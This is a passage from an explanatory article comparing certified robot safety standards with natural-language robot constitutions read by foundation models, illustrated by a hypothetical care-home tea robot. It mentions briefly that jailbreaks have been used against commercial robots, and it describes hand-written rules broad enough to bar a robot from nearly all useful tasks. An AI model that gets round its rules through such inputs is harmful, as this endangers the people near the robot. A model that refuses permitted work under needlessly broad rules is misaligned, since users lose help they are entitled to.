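# Robot safety standards and natural-language rules for robots run by foundation models

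## How robots are certified and what a robot constitution is

Robot safety standards are technical documents on how to find the dangers in a robot, reduce them, and show that the parts meant to protect people will work. Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, write the main ones. Following a standard is voluntary in principle, though manufacturers often gain a legal advantage by doing so.

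A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that the AI model running a robot is expected to follow. The model receives the rules in its prompt or during training. Until recently, robots could not use such rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists said in 2009 that Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics could not be built into a real machine because the laws "are in English". Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, removed that obstacle. The ones in robots read images and text and produce plans or movements. It is an open question whether a rule that such a model reads can count as a safety measure as people who certify machinery use the term.

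An imaginary care-home robot with wheels and one arm brings hot drinks to residents. It collects a cup from the kitchen, drives to the lounge, finds the person who asked for tea and hands it over. Its constitution includes the rule "do not hand a hot drink to someone who may be unable to hold it". A care assistant follows this rule almost without thinking, by noticing a tremor, a bandaged wrist or closing eyes, but a laser scanner that measures distance cannot detect these signs.

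### Hazards and what to do about them

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a public draft, uses the same definition. The care-home robot's hazards include a base that can roll onto a foot, an arm that can strike a face, a battery that can catch fire, and tea that can scald someone. Risk is the severity of a harm combined with its probability. The tea is the same hazard for a visiting daughter as for a resident with Parkinson's disease, but the risk is much higher for the resident.

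ISO 12100 sets the order in which remedies are applied. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself. For the tea, that might mean a lidded cup and a lower serving temperature; for the arm, less weight and less speed. Safeguards then deal with the remaining risk, such as a sensor that stops the arm when somebody leans into its path. Information for use comes last, and includes warnings, the manual and staff training. Design changes come first because they depend least on other things working. Lukewarm tea cannot scald anyone even if the electronics fail, whereas a sensor has to work when it is needed, and an instruction in the manual only helps if staff remember it. ISO's 2024 draft repeats this sequence under many headings, from batteries to collisions, and usually adds a clause on verification (checking that the product matches its specification) and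 validation (checking that it does its job in actual use).

A constitution fits this scheme awkwardly. It is written guidance, like information for use, but it is written for a machine. It also has to work as a safeguard, intervening at the moment of danger.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase risk. For example, if a robot should stop when a person comes too close and the stopping function breaks, everyone near the robot is in more danger, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The contents list of BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, includes safety functions that respond to a button, a position, a speed or a distance, such as emergency stop, speed-limit monitoring, monitored standstill,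 stopping-distance limiting, and monitoring of the separation between robot and person.

A demand is an event that requires a safeguard to act, such as a person stepping in front of the robot. A safe state is the condition the machine enters when something is wrong, which for most robots is a stop.

Certification usually means that an outside body has examined the safety evidence. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore, describes assessments by organisations such as the TÜVs, which are German inspection companies. An assessment often covers a component, such as a scanner or a safety controller, which makers can then reuse across industries. A robot's certified control layer consists of the sensors, safety controller and stopping circuits that have passed such an assessment. The term "certified robot" can mislead because the rest of the robot may contain software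 that no assessor has examined closely.

### Which standard covers which robot

Machinery standards come in three tiers. Type A standards contain principles for all machines, and the relevant one here is ISO 12100. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one type of protective device, across many machines. Examples are ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of control systems, and ISO 13850, on emergency stops. Type C standards cover one kind of machine. When a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it.

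ISO 10218, a type C standard, covers industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the factory, when it is legally "partly completed machinery" because it has no tool or task yet. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the installed arm, its tool and the safeguards for workers. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces the series from the first Part 1 in 2006 through the 2011 editions of both parts to the 2025 revision. In 2016, ISO issued a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that share space with people. The 2025 revision absorbed most of it. The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

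ISO 10218 does not cover a robot in the care home's lounge, which is open to residents and their grandchildren. The standard applies to industrial environments, which the text reproduced by BSI defines as workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The public summary of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes uses where the public, people of any age or non-professional adults may have access, and lists service robots among its examples.

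The standard for such robots is ISO 13482. The edition in force, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The draft of its successor covers service robots more broadly, in personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or worn on the body. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying and water-borne robots, and robots that are medical devices. The last exclusion could apply to a care-home robot if its maker sold it to dispense medicine as well as tea. The draft has a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions", which follows the usual order of safer design first, then safeguards, then information for use. In a footnote to the list of reference standards, ISO warns designers to consider whether the figures in some of those standards suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

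IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry, from the first hazard analysis onwards. It is meant to help committees write standards for their own sectors, and to be used directly where a sector has none. The standard derived from it for machinery is IEC 62061, which IEC (2026) reissued in consolidated form in March. A robot maker may therefore depend on IEC 61508 through components and derived standards without ever applying it to the whole machine.

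In early December 2026 the editions in force are ISO 12100:2010, both parts of ISO 10218:2025, ISO 13482:2014 and IEC 61508:2010. Most of them are due to be replaced. INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, has reported a revision of ISO 12100. ISO's catalogue lists a final draft of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in the approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary, reported that the draft was still in that phase on 21 September, and no notice of publication seems to have followed. ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, is much further from publication and was a working draft in April 2026.

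The third edition of IEC 61508 is close. IEC (2010) published the current edition on 30 April of that year, before anyone was running a robot with a language model. Voting on Part 1 of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, with no sign of publication by early December. IEC's list of changes includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, which it classes as a software technology. This clarification is unlikely to help robot makers much, because the related requirements in Part 1 are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The list also cites particular clauses for human factors and security, but none for AI.

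Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The text BSI publishes of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 shows that the European standards committee CEN approved it without modification on 3 January 2025, and that national bodies must withdraw any conflicting standards by March 2027. Hartmann and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in describing the edition as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement. The edition also contains an annex that matches its clauses to the EU's Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

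### How reliable a safety function must be

Some hazards require a more reliable safety function than others, so the standards grade reliability. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. Under ISO's draft standard for service robots, the designer determines the required level from the severity of the possible harm, the probability of the dangerous event, and the possibility of avoiding it. For a frail, elderly person who cannot get up from an armchair, a scald is both serious and hard to avoid.

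Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates, measured in one of two ways depending on how often the safeguard is needed. A sprinkler system may go unused for years, so it is rated by the chance that it fails when there is a fire. A sensor that detects people near a moving arm works all day and is rated by dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 sets the boundary between rare and frequent demands at one per year.

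| Safety integrity level | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Rare demands: chance of failure per demand | Performance level with a similar hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | PL b and PL c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | PL d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | PL e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act when it should. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count. At SIL 2, or PL d, a function running continuously would fail dangerously on average once every 114 to 1,140 years. A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so across that fleet the same function would fail dangerously about one to nine times a year.

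The hot-drink rule would belong in the column for frequent demands. If three of forty residents cannot safely hold a cup, and each resident has four hot drinks a day, there would be twelve demands on the rule each day. The rule also fits the definition of a safety function fairly well, since its failure immediately puts a resident at greater risk, but nobody has assigned it a row in the table.

The figures cover only random failures, as when a relay wears out and sticks. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer has typed the wrong stopping distance, the robot will stop too late every time, and statistics on relays will not reveal the mistake. IEC 61508 addresses such mistakes by setting requirements for how people specify, write and check a system. A component's "systematic capability" describes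 how well it meets these requirements. According to IEC, one aim of the third edition is to separate this capability more clearly from the SIL that the function requires.

### From the camera to the motor

A common design for a robot run by foundation models has four layers, though some makers use a single model for both planning and movement.

At the top, a reasoning model receives the camera images, the resident's request and any text the operator has put in the prompt. It produces a plan in words, such as "pick up the blue cup, drive to the chair by the window, hand over the cup." An action model takes one step of the plan and the current image and produces short movements, such as a new position for the gripper or a new speed for the wheels. Below that, a low-level controller, which is ordinary control software, calculates the motor currents and corrects them many times a second.

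The certified control layer runs alongside these three and can overrule them. It has its own sensors and comparatively simple logic, and it cuts the power or applies the brakes when a limit is crossed, regardless of the models' commands. It does not check the plan, so if the reasoning model sends the tea to a man who has fallen asleep, and the arm approaches him slowly and gently, no certified limit is crossed and the layer does not intervene.

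Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term semantic safety for avoiding harms that depend on what things are and mean. Their examples include a soft toy on a hot stove, peanuts for a person with a nut allergy, and a knife pointing at somebody. They stress that nobody can list all such constraints. They write that robotics safety research was until recently mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards in the robot's immediate surroundings.

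A constitution applies at the top of the stack, where the robot's plans are still in words. The reasoning model can read it while planning, or the same model or another can use it to check a step before the robot carries it out. In the check described by Sermanet and colleagues, the model receives the constitution, an image, a short description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and must say whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one case, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, answered that this was a violation because of the fire hazard, proposed turning off the stove first, and cited the rule it had applied. In the care home, the equivalent would be to refuse to hand over the tea and suggest putting the cup on a side table and calling a member of staff.

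The learned rule layer does this. It consists of the constitution, which is a text file that does nothing on its own, and the model that interprets the constitution and allows or refuses actions.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in training

The idea of a constitution comes from Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the results replace human judgements as training data. The principles shape the model during training, so the finished model does not need them in its prompt.

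Robot constitutions have mostly been put in the model's prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. One, by Ahn and colleagues in 2024, was written by hand for a language model that controlled a robot and criticised its own proposals. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind later defined theirs as rules of safe behaviour in natural language "loaded as a preamble in the prompt", and generated the rules from images and hospital injury reports. In both cases, the rules affect the model's behaviour only when they are in its prompt.

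A manager at the care home who learns that a resident has broken her wrist can add a line about her to the robot's prompt before the next round of tea, and an inspector can read that line. Sermanet and colleagues stress the value of a text that people can read and amend. They decline to recommend one universal constitution because rules have to suit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. But a rule in a prompt shares the model's attention with everything else there, including whatever the residents say to the robot. People have already used jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model break its rules, against commercial robots.

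Rules trained into a model do not depend on someone loading the right file. But an inspector cannot find a particular rule, such as one about hot drinks, by reading the model's weights. To change a rule, the maker has to train the model again and then check what else the training changed.

A working robot is likely to have both learned rules and a written constitution. The model's developer will have trained it to generally avoid hurting people, and the care home's supplier will add the rule about hot drinks to the prompt. Both affect what the robot does when a resident with an unsteady hand says, "I'm fine, give it here." If the supplier replaces the model with a newer one, the learned rules can change even though the constitution stays the same.

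## The view that only certified controls count as safety

Functional safety engineers traditionally give a constitution no "safety credit", meaning they do not count it as a safety measure. The maker can include one, and it may make the care-home robot behave better, but the robot has to be safe enough without it.

Credit is the amount of risk reduction that a designer may count when showing that a machine is safe enough. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows how to calculate it for a safeguard that is rarely needed. If a dangerous event would otherwise cause an accident once a year, and the safeguard fails one time in 200 when needed, an accident happens about once in 200 years. On the care-home robot, the event might be an overheating battery and the safeguard a thermal cut-out. The designer may count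 the 200-fold reduction because there is evidence for the cut-out's failure rate. A line in the constitution telling the robot to unplug itself when the battery gets hot would add no credit.

This view has a basis in IEC 61508, which separates the machine that can do harm (the "equipment under control") from the safety systems that protect people from it. The machine also has an ordinary control system, which runs it in normal use. Lundteigen explains that designers first assess the hazards of the machine and its ordinary control system, then add safety systems. The reasoning model that plans the tea round belongs to the ordinary control system, and its mistakes are therefore among the dangers the safety systems are meant to catch. The constitution is part of that model's input, so counting it as a safeguard would mean relying on the model to protect people from its own mistakes.

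A maker that depends on the model for safety can't avoid functional safety requirements by leaving the model outside the safety system. Lundteigen notes that safety on many machines depends on control functions that operate continuously in normal use, and that those functions then fall within functional safety. If residents avoid scalds only because the model obeys the hot-drink rule at every handover, the model is acting as a safety controller and has to meet the requirements for one. The maker can either claim no safety benefit from the rule or show that the model meets the whole standard.

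Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid-robot company Generative Bionics, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that a machine may be clever on average and still not be "safe in the worst case". His company combines AI with a touch-sensitive skin and separate safety-critical controls. In the care home, where twelve drinks a day are meant for residents who cannot safely hold them, a model that chose correctly 99 times in 100 would still hand over a dangerous cup about once every eight days.

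### The life cycle of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides the work on a safety system into sixteen phases, from the first concept to scrapping the equipment. These phases apply, for example, to the function that stops the robot's arm when someone comes too close.

The maker begins by describing the machine and defining what the analysis will cover. Lundteigen warns against dividing the equipment too finely, because dangers often arise where systems interact. A maker who analyzed only the arm would miss the possibility that the base rolls forward while the arm is reaching out.

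The next step is hazard and risk analysis. People who know the equipment's design, operation and maintenance usually meet in a workshop and use checklists to work out what could go wrong. They estimate how often each dangerous event might happen and how bad it could be, then compare the result with a level of risk that the authorities, the company or society accepts. For the arm, they might consider a resident who leans forward to pick up a dropped blanket just as the gripper swings past.

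The maker must reduce the risk from its estimated level to an acceptable one. In the phase called allocation, the maker divides this reduction among several measures, which the ILO Encyclopaedia says can be mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic or physical as well as programmable. For example, padding on the arm might provide part of the reduction and a stopping function the rest. The stopping function then receives a SIL that matches its share. A SIL always applies to a single function, so strictly speaking a robot as a whole cannot be "SIL 2".

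The maker next writes the safety requirements specification, a mandatory document that lists every safety function with its SIL. An entry for the arm might read: "When the scanner detects a person within 0.8 metres of the moving arm, bring the arm to a standstill within 0.4 seconds of detection." An engineer can build to this requirement, and a tester can check whether the robot meets it. The hot-drink rule contains nothing this definite. Its phrase "someone who may be unable to hold it" does not specify how much tremor is too much, how sure the robot must be, or what it should do about a resident whose hands are under a blanket.

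During design, engineers turn the specification into sensors, circuits and software. Higher SILs place stricter requirements on all of these, and on the tools and procedures used to build them. Engineers carry out verification alongside this work, checking the result of each phase against its requirements and calculating whether the hardware is reliable enough.

Validation comes after installation. For a stopping function, it means testing the function on the finished machine in the place where it will work, together with the other protective measures. The maker has to plan these tests in advance, along with installation and maintenance, so that nobody can change the tests later to let a poorly performing machine pass.

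Operation typically lasts 10 to 30 years in industrial facilities, according to Lundteigen. During that time the operator records failures, uses the records to recalculate reliability, and replaces or tests parts more often where reliability is worse than expected. While a safety function is out of service for repair, another measure must take its place. After a modification, work must return to whichever earlier phase the change affects, which is awkward when suppliers replace models every few months.

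A constitution could go through parts of this cycle. Its writers can start from a hazard analysis, and the operator can log the robot's wrong decisions. The middle steps are the problem, because the maker must state exactly what the function does and then show that the design does it.

### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

Random hardware faults get a failure rate because parts of the same type wear out at different times, and records from many machines reveal how often. The arithmetic is then fairly simple. Suppose a relay in the battery cut-out fails dangerously once in a million hours, that nothing reveals the failure, and that a technician tests the relay once a year. A failure will stay hidden for half a year on average. The chance of finding the relay broken at a random moment is therefore the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests:

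0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

This relay would make the cut-out fail on about one demand in 230, which is good enough for SIL 2. Testing the relay twice a year would halve that probability. A second relay could reduce it further if the two do not fail for the same reason.

Duplicate components and annual tests offer little protection against systematic failures. A second copy of a faulty program contains the same fault, and a test finds it only if the tester happens to reproduce the right conditions. Lundteigen writes that systematic faults cannot always be included in reliability calculations, and that the calculated failure figures leave out some types of failure. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 relies instead on rules for how people work. Part 3 sets the rules for software, including the development process and the choice of programming methods and tools, and they grow stricter as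 the SIL rises. The SIL of a piece of software therefore largely reflects how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it.

Engineers would class most mistakes by a foundation model as systematic, because its weights do not wear out. If the model mistakes a Parkinson's tremor for a friendly wave, it will tend to do so again with the same resident in the same light. The relay calculation is therefore unsuitable for these faults. The software rules do not fit either, because they assume that somebody designed the logic. Nobody wrote the part of the model that recognises a tremor, so a reviewer has no design to examine and no line of code to trace back to a requirement.

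One objection to this argument is historical. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many automation and safety professionals doubted that anyone should use them for safety. Lundteigen lists their reasons: software was harder to understand and verify than relays, its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, changes could introduce new faults, and there was no accepted way to develop the software. All four reasons apply to foundation models today, yet programmable controllers are now routine in safety systems.

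The history is a good reason not to say that learned rules can never count as safety, but it is less useful to a maker who wants credit for them now. Industry answered the doubts about software by agreeing on methods for writing and checking it, which were set out in the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Nobody has yet agreed on equivalent methods for a model that interprets a constitution.

### Who may assess a safety function

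IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment by someone independent of the people who built the system, and the required degree of independence rises with the SIL. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, quotes the table from the 2010 edition. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, and SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, depending on the circumstances. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. Where a system has several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the independence required.

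An internal body can qualify as an "independent organisation" if its management and resources are separate from those of the development team, according to a note in the standard cited by Omron, which also makes automation equipment. A small firm may need an outsider even when only an independent person is required. Certifiers sell this service. Intertek (2026), for example, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above, and to review projects stage by stage before that. The third edition of IEC 61508 will apply independence requirements more widely, since IEC lists new ones for "functional safety assurance activities" in general.

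Independent assessment is probably the easiest of the demands for a robot constitution to satisfy. A function at SIL 2 may need only assessors from a separate department, and a large AI company could set one up or hire a certifier. But while the assessors could read the constitution and watch the robot at work, they would have no specification precise enough for them to judge whether an odd decision was a failure.

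### What ISO 10218 asks of an industrial robot

IEC 61508 describes a process for any industry, and ISO 10218 turns it into specific requirements for robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision's main aim was to make explicit the functional-safety requirements that earlier editions had implied.

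Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. As Hartmann and colleagues report, a Class I robot has a moving arm of no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. Safety functions need PL d or SIL 2 on a Class II robot, but only PL b or SIL 1 on a Class I robot. The 2011 edition required the higher level for all robots, so the change makes small, weak machines cheaper to certify.

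A binding annex lists the safety functions, the event that triggers each one and the result it must produce. For each function on the robot, the manufacturer must also tell the buyer the PL or SIL, the rate of dangerous failures per hour, the share of faults the system detects by itself, the number of hardware faults it can tolerate, and the response time. The hot-drink rule could supply a trigger ("a resident may be unable to hold the cup") and a result ("keep hold of the cup"), but nobody could supply the other information for it.

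Some robots have to touch people as part of their work, so Part 2 of the standard distinguishes clamping, in which the body part cannot move away, from a brief impact after which it can recoil. It gives force and pressure limits in both situations for 29 regions of the body, using figures that were originally pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066. Contact with the face or head requires a separate assessment. The limits are in an annex that is formally guidance, but the main text requires the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, to measure forces and pressures during contact. Integrators can reduce these forces and pressures by rounding edges, enlarging the contact area or adding soft surfaces.

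Finally, Part 1 pairs each design requirement with ways to check it, in a table that has grown from eight pages to nearly nineteen. The methods range from tests and measurements to a review of the risk assessment. Hartmann and colleagues note that the committee turned this table from a binding list into guidance, so engineers must still check every requirement but have some freedom in how they do it.

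These rules suit quantities a robot maker can measure. The care-home robot could meet every contact limit and still tip tea over a resident's wrist, because its touch might be very light.

### What ISO 13482 adds among the public

ISO 10218 would not apply to the care-home robot in any case, because the scope printed by BSI excludes healthcare robots and aids for physically impaired people, as well as places open to the public. The draft second edition of ISO 13482 shows how many more hazards there are outside a factory.

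ISO's draft includes a clause on whether people are aware of the robot, because it has to allow for those who do not know that one is behind them. Other clauses deal with mental stress, robots that lose their balance while carrying loads, navigation, and robots that use lifts. The draft separates collisions from physical contact during interaction with a person, which matters for a robot whose job is to put a cup in someone's hand. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits.

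Engineers can also cite the draft's treatment of autonomous decisions in support of their view. The clause on these decisions is among the general safety requirements, with clauses on noise, static electricity and environmental conditions, so the draft treats a robot's decisions as something that may need safeguards. A separate chapter covers the control functions that provide protection, such as stopping, limiting speed and force, and sensing objects. A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions, as in ISO 10218.

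So a robot in the lounge presents more kinds of hazard than one in a factory, and its controls must be just as reliable. If anything, they must be more reliable, because the residents are frail.

### How far away the robot must stop

The demand for a known response time has physical consequences for a robot that relies on speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so its response time affects how much distance it needs. The formula for that distance first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 and is now in a binding annex to ISO 10218-2.

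Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 metres a second. The control system needs some time to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The person keeps walking throughout. The arm moves at full speed during the reaction time and, if it brakes evenly, at half that speed on average while stopping. With v for the person's speed, u for the arm's speed, r for the reaction time and s for the stopping time, the distance is:

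S = v(r + s) + ur + us/2

A certified scanner and controller might react in 0.1 seconds, while a large model that reasons in words before it acts might take 2 seconds (an illustrative figure).

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 0.64 m | 3.68 m |
| Arm moves before braking starts | 0.05 m | 1.00 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
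| Total | about 0.77 m | about 4.8 m |

The full calculation adds allowances for an outstretched hand and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 centimetres. Slowing the arm shortens the distance only a little, because most of it comes from the person's walking. At 0.25 metres a second, the top speed for a Class I robot, the two totals would be about 0.70 and 4.2 metres.

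With a margin of 0.77 metres, the robot can move around a lounge and pause when somebody passes, but with a margin of 4.8 metres it would stand still for most of the day. It also has to come within arm's length to hand over a cup, so the maker would have to switch to limiting its force and speed for the last part of the approach.

The figures do not transfer directly to a care home, because the formula comes from a standard for workplaces. ISO's draft for service robots cites another standard, ISO 13855, on how fast people approach machinery, and the draft's warning about elderly people and children applies to that reference, among others. Many residents walk much more slowly than 1.6 metres a second, but a visiting grandchild running at 3 metres a second would increase the shorter distance to about 1.3 metres.

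To do this calculation for a real model, an engineer would need to know the longest it can take to respond, with good reason to believe that it will never take longer. An average response time is not enough, and developers do not always supply even that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that helps robots understand their surroundings, gives no response time. Customers reach the model through an application programming interface, so network delays could add to the model's own response time.

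### How far developers agree

Google DeepMind does not present its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models as certified controls. Its web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop when this happens. However, it says this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and is part of continuing research. The page also tells customers that the company has not tested the models on every make of robot and that customers are responsible for safe use.

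In the model card of July 2026, Google DeepMind goes further and prohibits users from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport, or in other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Users must also exercise discretion before deploying the models in commercial or public places. The ban would almost certainly cover a care-home robot that carries hot tea to frail people, whatever its constitution contained.

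Such restrictions protect a company from lawsuits, so lawyers might insist on them even if the engineers fully trusted the model. They are therefore only moderate evidence of what Google DeepMind thinks its models can do. The remark about stopping near people is stronger evidence because it concerns one particular function and denies it the same status that functional-safety engineers would.

The agreement is only partial. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards, including semantic safety, to slices of Swiss cheese that each have holes but together prevent accidents. The model card reports significant gains over earlier results in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety. A functional-safety engineer could accept all of this as good practice and still ask how often the semantic safeguards fail. Without evidence of that, the engineer can't count them in the risk calculation.

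### Hot drinks and cold ones

The main weakness of the engineers' view is that a certified stop does not distinguish a hot drink from a cold one. If the arm slowly and gently brings scalding tea to a sleeping man, refusing to count the constitution as a safety measure does not protect him, because the constitution is the only measure that addresses his being asleep.

Engineers can respond by changing the robot or its task until the danger no longer depends on judgement. A temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from picking up a cup above a set limit. This replaces "hot" with a measured temperature, which engineers know how to build a reliable function around. Alternatively, the kitchen could send out only lukewarm drinks in lidded cups, or the robot could place every cup on a side table out of the residents' reach for a care assistant to hand over.

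These measures are better than a rule that a model has to interpret, at least for this hazard. They work even when the resident hides her bandaged wrist under a blanket or the supplier updates the model. ISO 12100 puts safer design first for the same reason.

Certified controls take more work as the number of tasks grows. Someone has to foresee each hazard and find a measurable substitute for it, and a temperature sensor does not help when the robot offers a biscuit containing peanuts. If a maker restricts the robot wherever no such substitute exists, the robot may be safe but do little more than carry things, which leaves little reason to install a foundation model. In the lounge, a resident with steady hands who likes her tea hot would have to wait for a member of staff to serve it.

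## The view that written rules cover hazards certified controls cannot see

A robot can stay within its speed and force limits and still hand a peanut biscuit to someone with a peanut allergy. Google DeepMind's robotics researchers, who have made most of the case for robot constitutions, start from semantic hazards like this one. They argue that these hazards are common in everyday places and too varied to list in advance, and they want to govern them with rules in plain text.

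Figures on household accidents give the argument some support. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites the National Safety Council's count of 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Limits on the speed and force of a robot's arm do little to prevent poisoning or choking. But almost none of these accidents involved robots, so the figures identify household dangers but don't measure how much a robot would add to them.

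The researchers do not propose to remove the certified controls. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes combining traditional physical safety measures with AI safety measures.

A written rule about peanuts can be useful even if a model already knows that they can kill someone with an allergy. Sermanet and colleagues argue that models differ in what they know, and that the small, fast models suited to robots may know too little about safety. A shared text sets the same standard for all of them. It also lets people decide what that standard is, which they cannot do if each model applies its own common sense.

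### Rules written by hand

In January 2024, Ahn and colleagues published a hand-written constitution for AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that used foundation models to choose tasks for a fleet of robots. Some rules described the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm. Others were safety rules that barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

Bans this broad cause few problems when the robots are collecting research data in an office. But the care-home robot could do almost nothing under them, since handing over tea involves a person and boiling the water involves an appliance. To be useful, it would need narrower rules with many exceptions. Sermanet and colleagues criticise hand-written constitutions for this reason. They want rules for the "long tail", the huge number of situations that are each unlikely but together make up much of the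 danger, and they doubt that people can write enough rules to cover it.

### Turning scenes into rules

Their alternative, from 2025, is to have models generate the rules from records of real places and real accidents.

The process starts with harmless scenes, taken from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded during everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model used throughout, generates an edit that would make a scene risky, such as "add a small child next to the robot", and an image generator applies it. This means the researchers don't have to stage the scenes with real children. They compare the process to nightmares, which may help people rehearse for rare dangers.

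Gemini then writes several contexts for the altered picture, each with some instructions that would be desirable there and some that would not. The same instruction, such as picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing up after dinner. In the same step, Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

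A second source is a US surveillance system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. The researchers used 338,265 cases from 2023. The reports are short; one describes a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron. Gemini turns each report into a scene set shortly before the accident, from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, such as a child's parent. It includes actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a 68-year-old woman who cannot reach the top shelf of her closet is about to fetch a chair to stand on.

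These sources and a collection of ethical dilemmas produced nearly three million instructions. The robot constitutions the researchers tested contain only rules from the pictures, but those rules also improved the model's answers about the hospital cases.

For the care home, the process might start with a photograph of the lounge. The image generator adds a man asleep in an armchair, and Gemini adds the context that a robot is serving afternoon tea. "Put the cup on the side table" would be a desirable instruction and "place the cup in his hand" an undesirable one. The resulting rule might be "I should not hand hot drinks to people who are asleep".

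### Merging and amending

A list of thousands of such rules is repetitive, so Sermanet and colleagues tried several ways of shortening it. The simplest was to pick rules at random. Another was to have a model sort the rules by theme and summarise each theme, which reduced 765 rules to a constitution of 306 lines. The lines range from "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person" to "I should recycle materials whenever possible." A third method, auto-merging, goes through the list one rule at a time and adds a rule to the constitution only if no earlier rule covers it and it creates no ethical conflict.

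In the last step, auto-amending, a model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats the process with the amended rule. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon that followed it strictly might refuse to make a life-saving cut. An amendment about minimising harm would allow the surgery.

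The rule about sleeping residents would soon need an exception too. A blind resident may sit with her eyes closed while she is awake and waiting for her tea. An amendment could tell the robot to speak to her first and hand over the cup if she answers. But a resident with dementia might say yes to everything, and the rule would need another amendment.

The researchers found that after ten rounds, rules tend to be both general and wordy. The method also depends on which situations the models running it generate. If Gemini never generates one involving the resident with dementia, no amendment will mention her unless someone reviewing the finished text thinks of her. The researchers want people to have the final say and advise reviewing any constitution carefully before using it.

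### How often the model agreed with people

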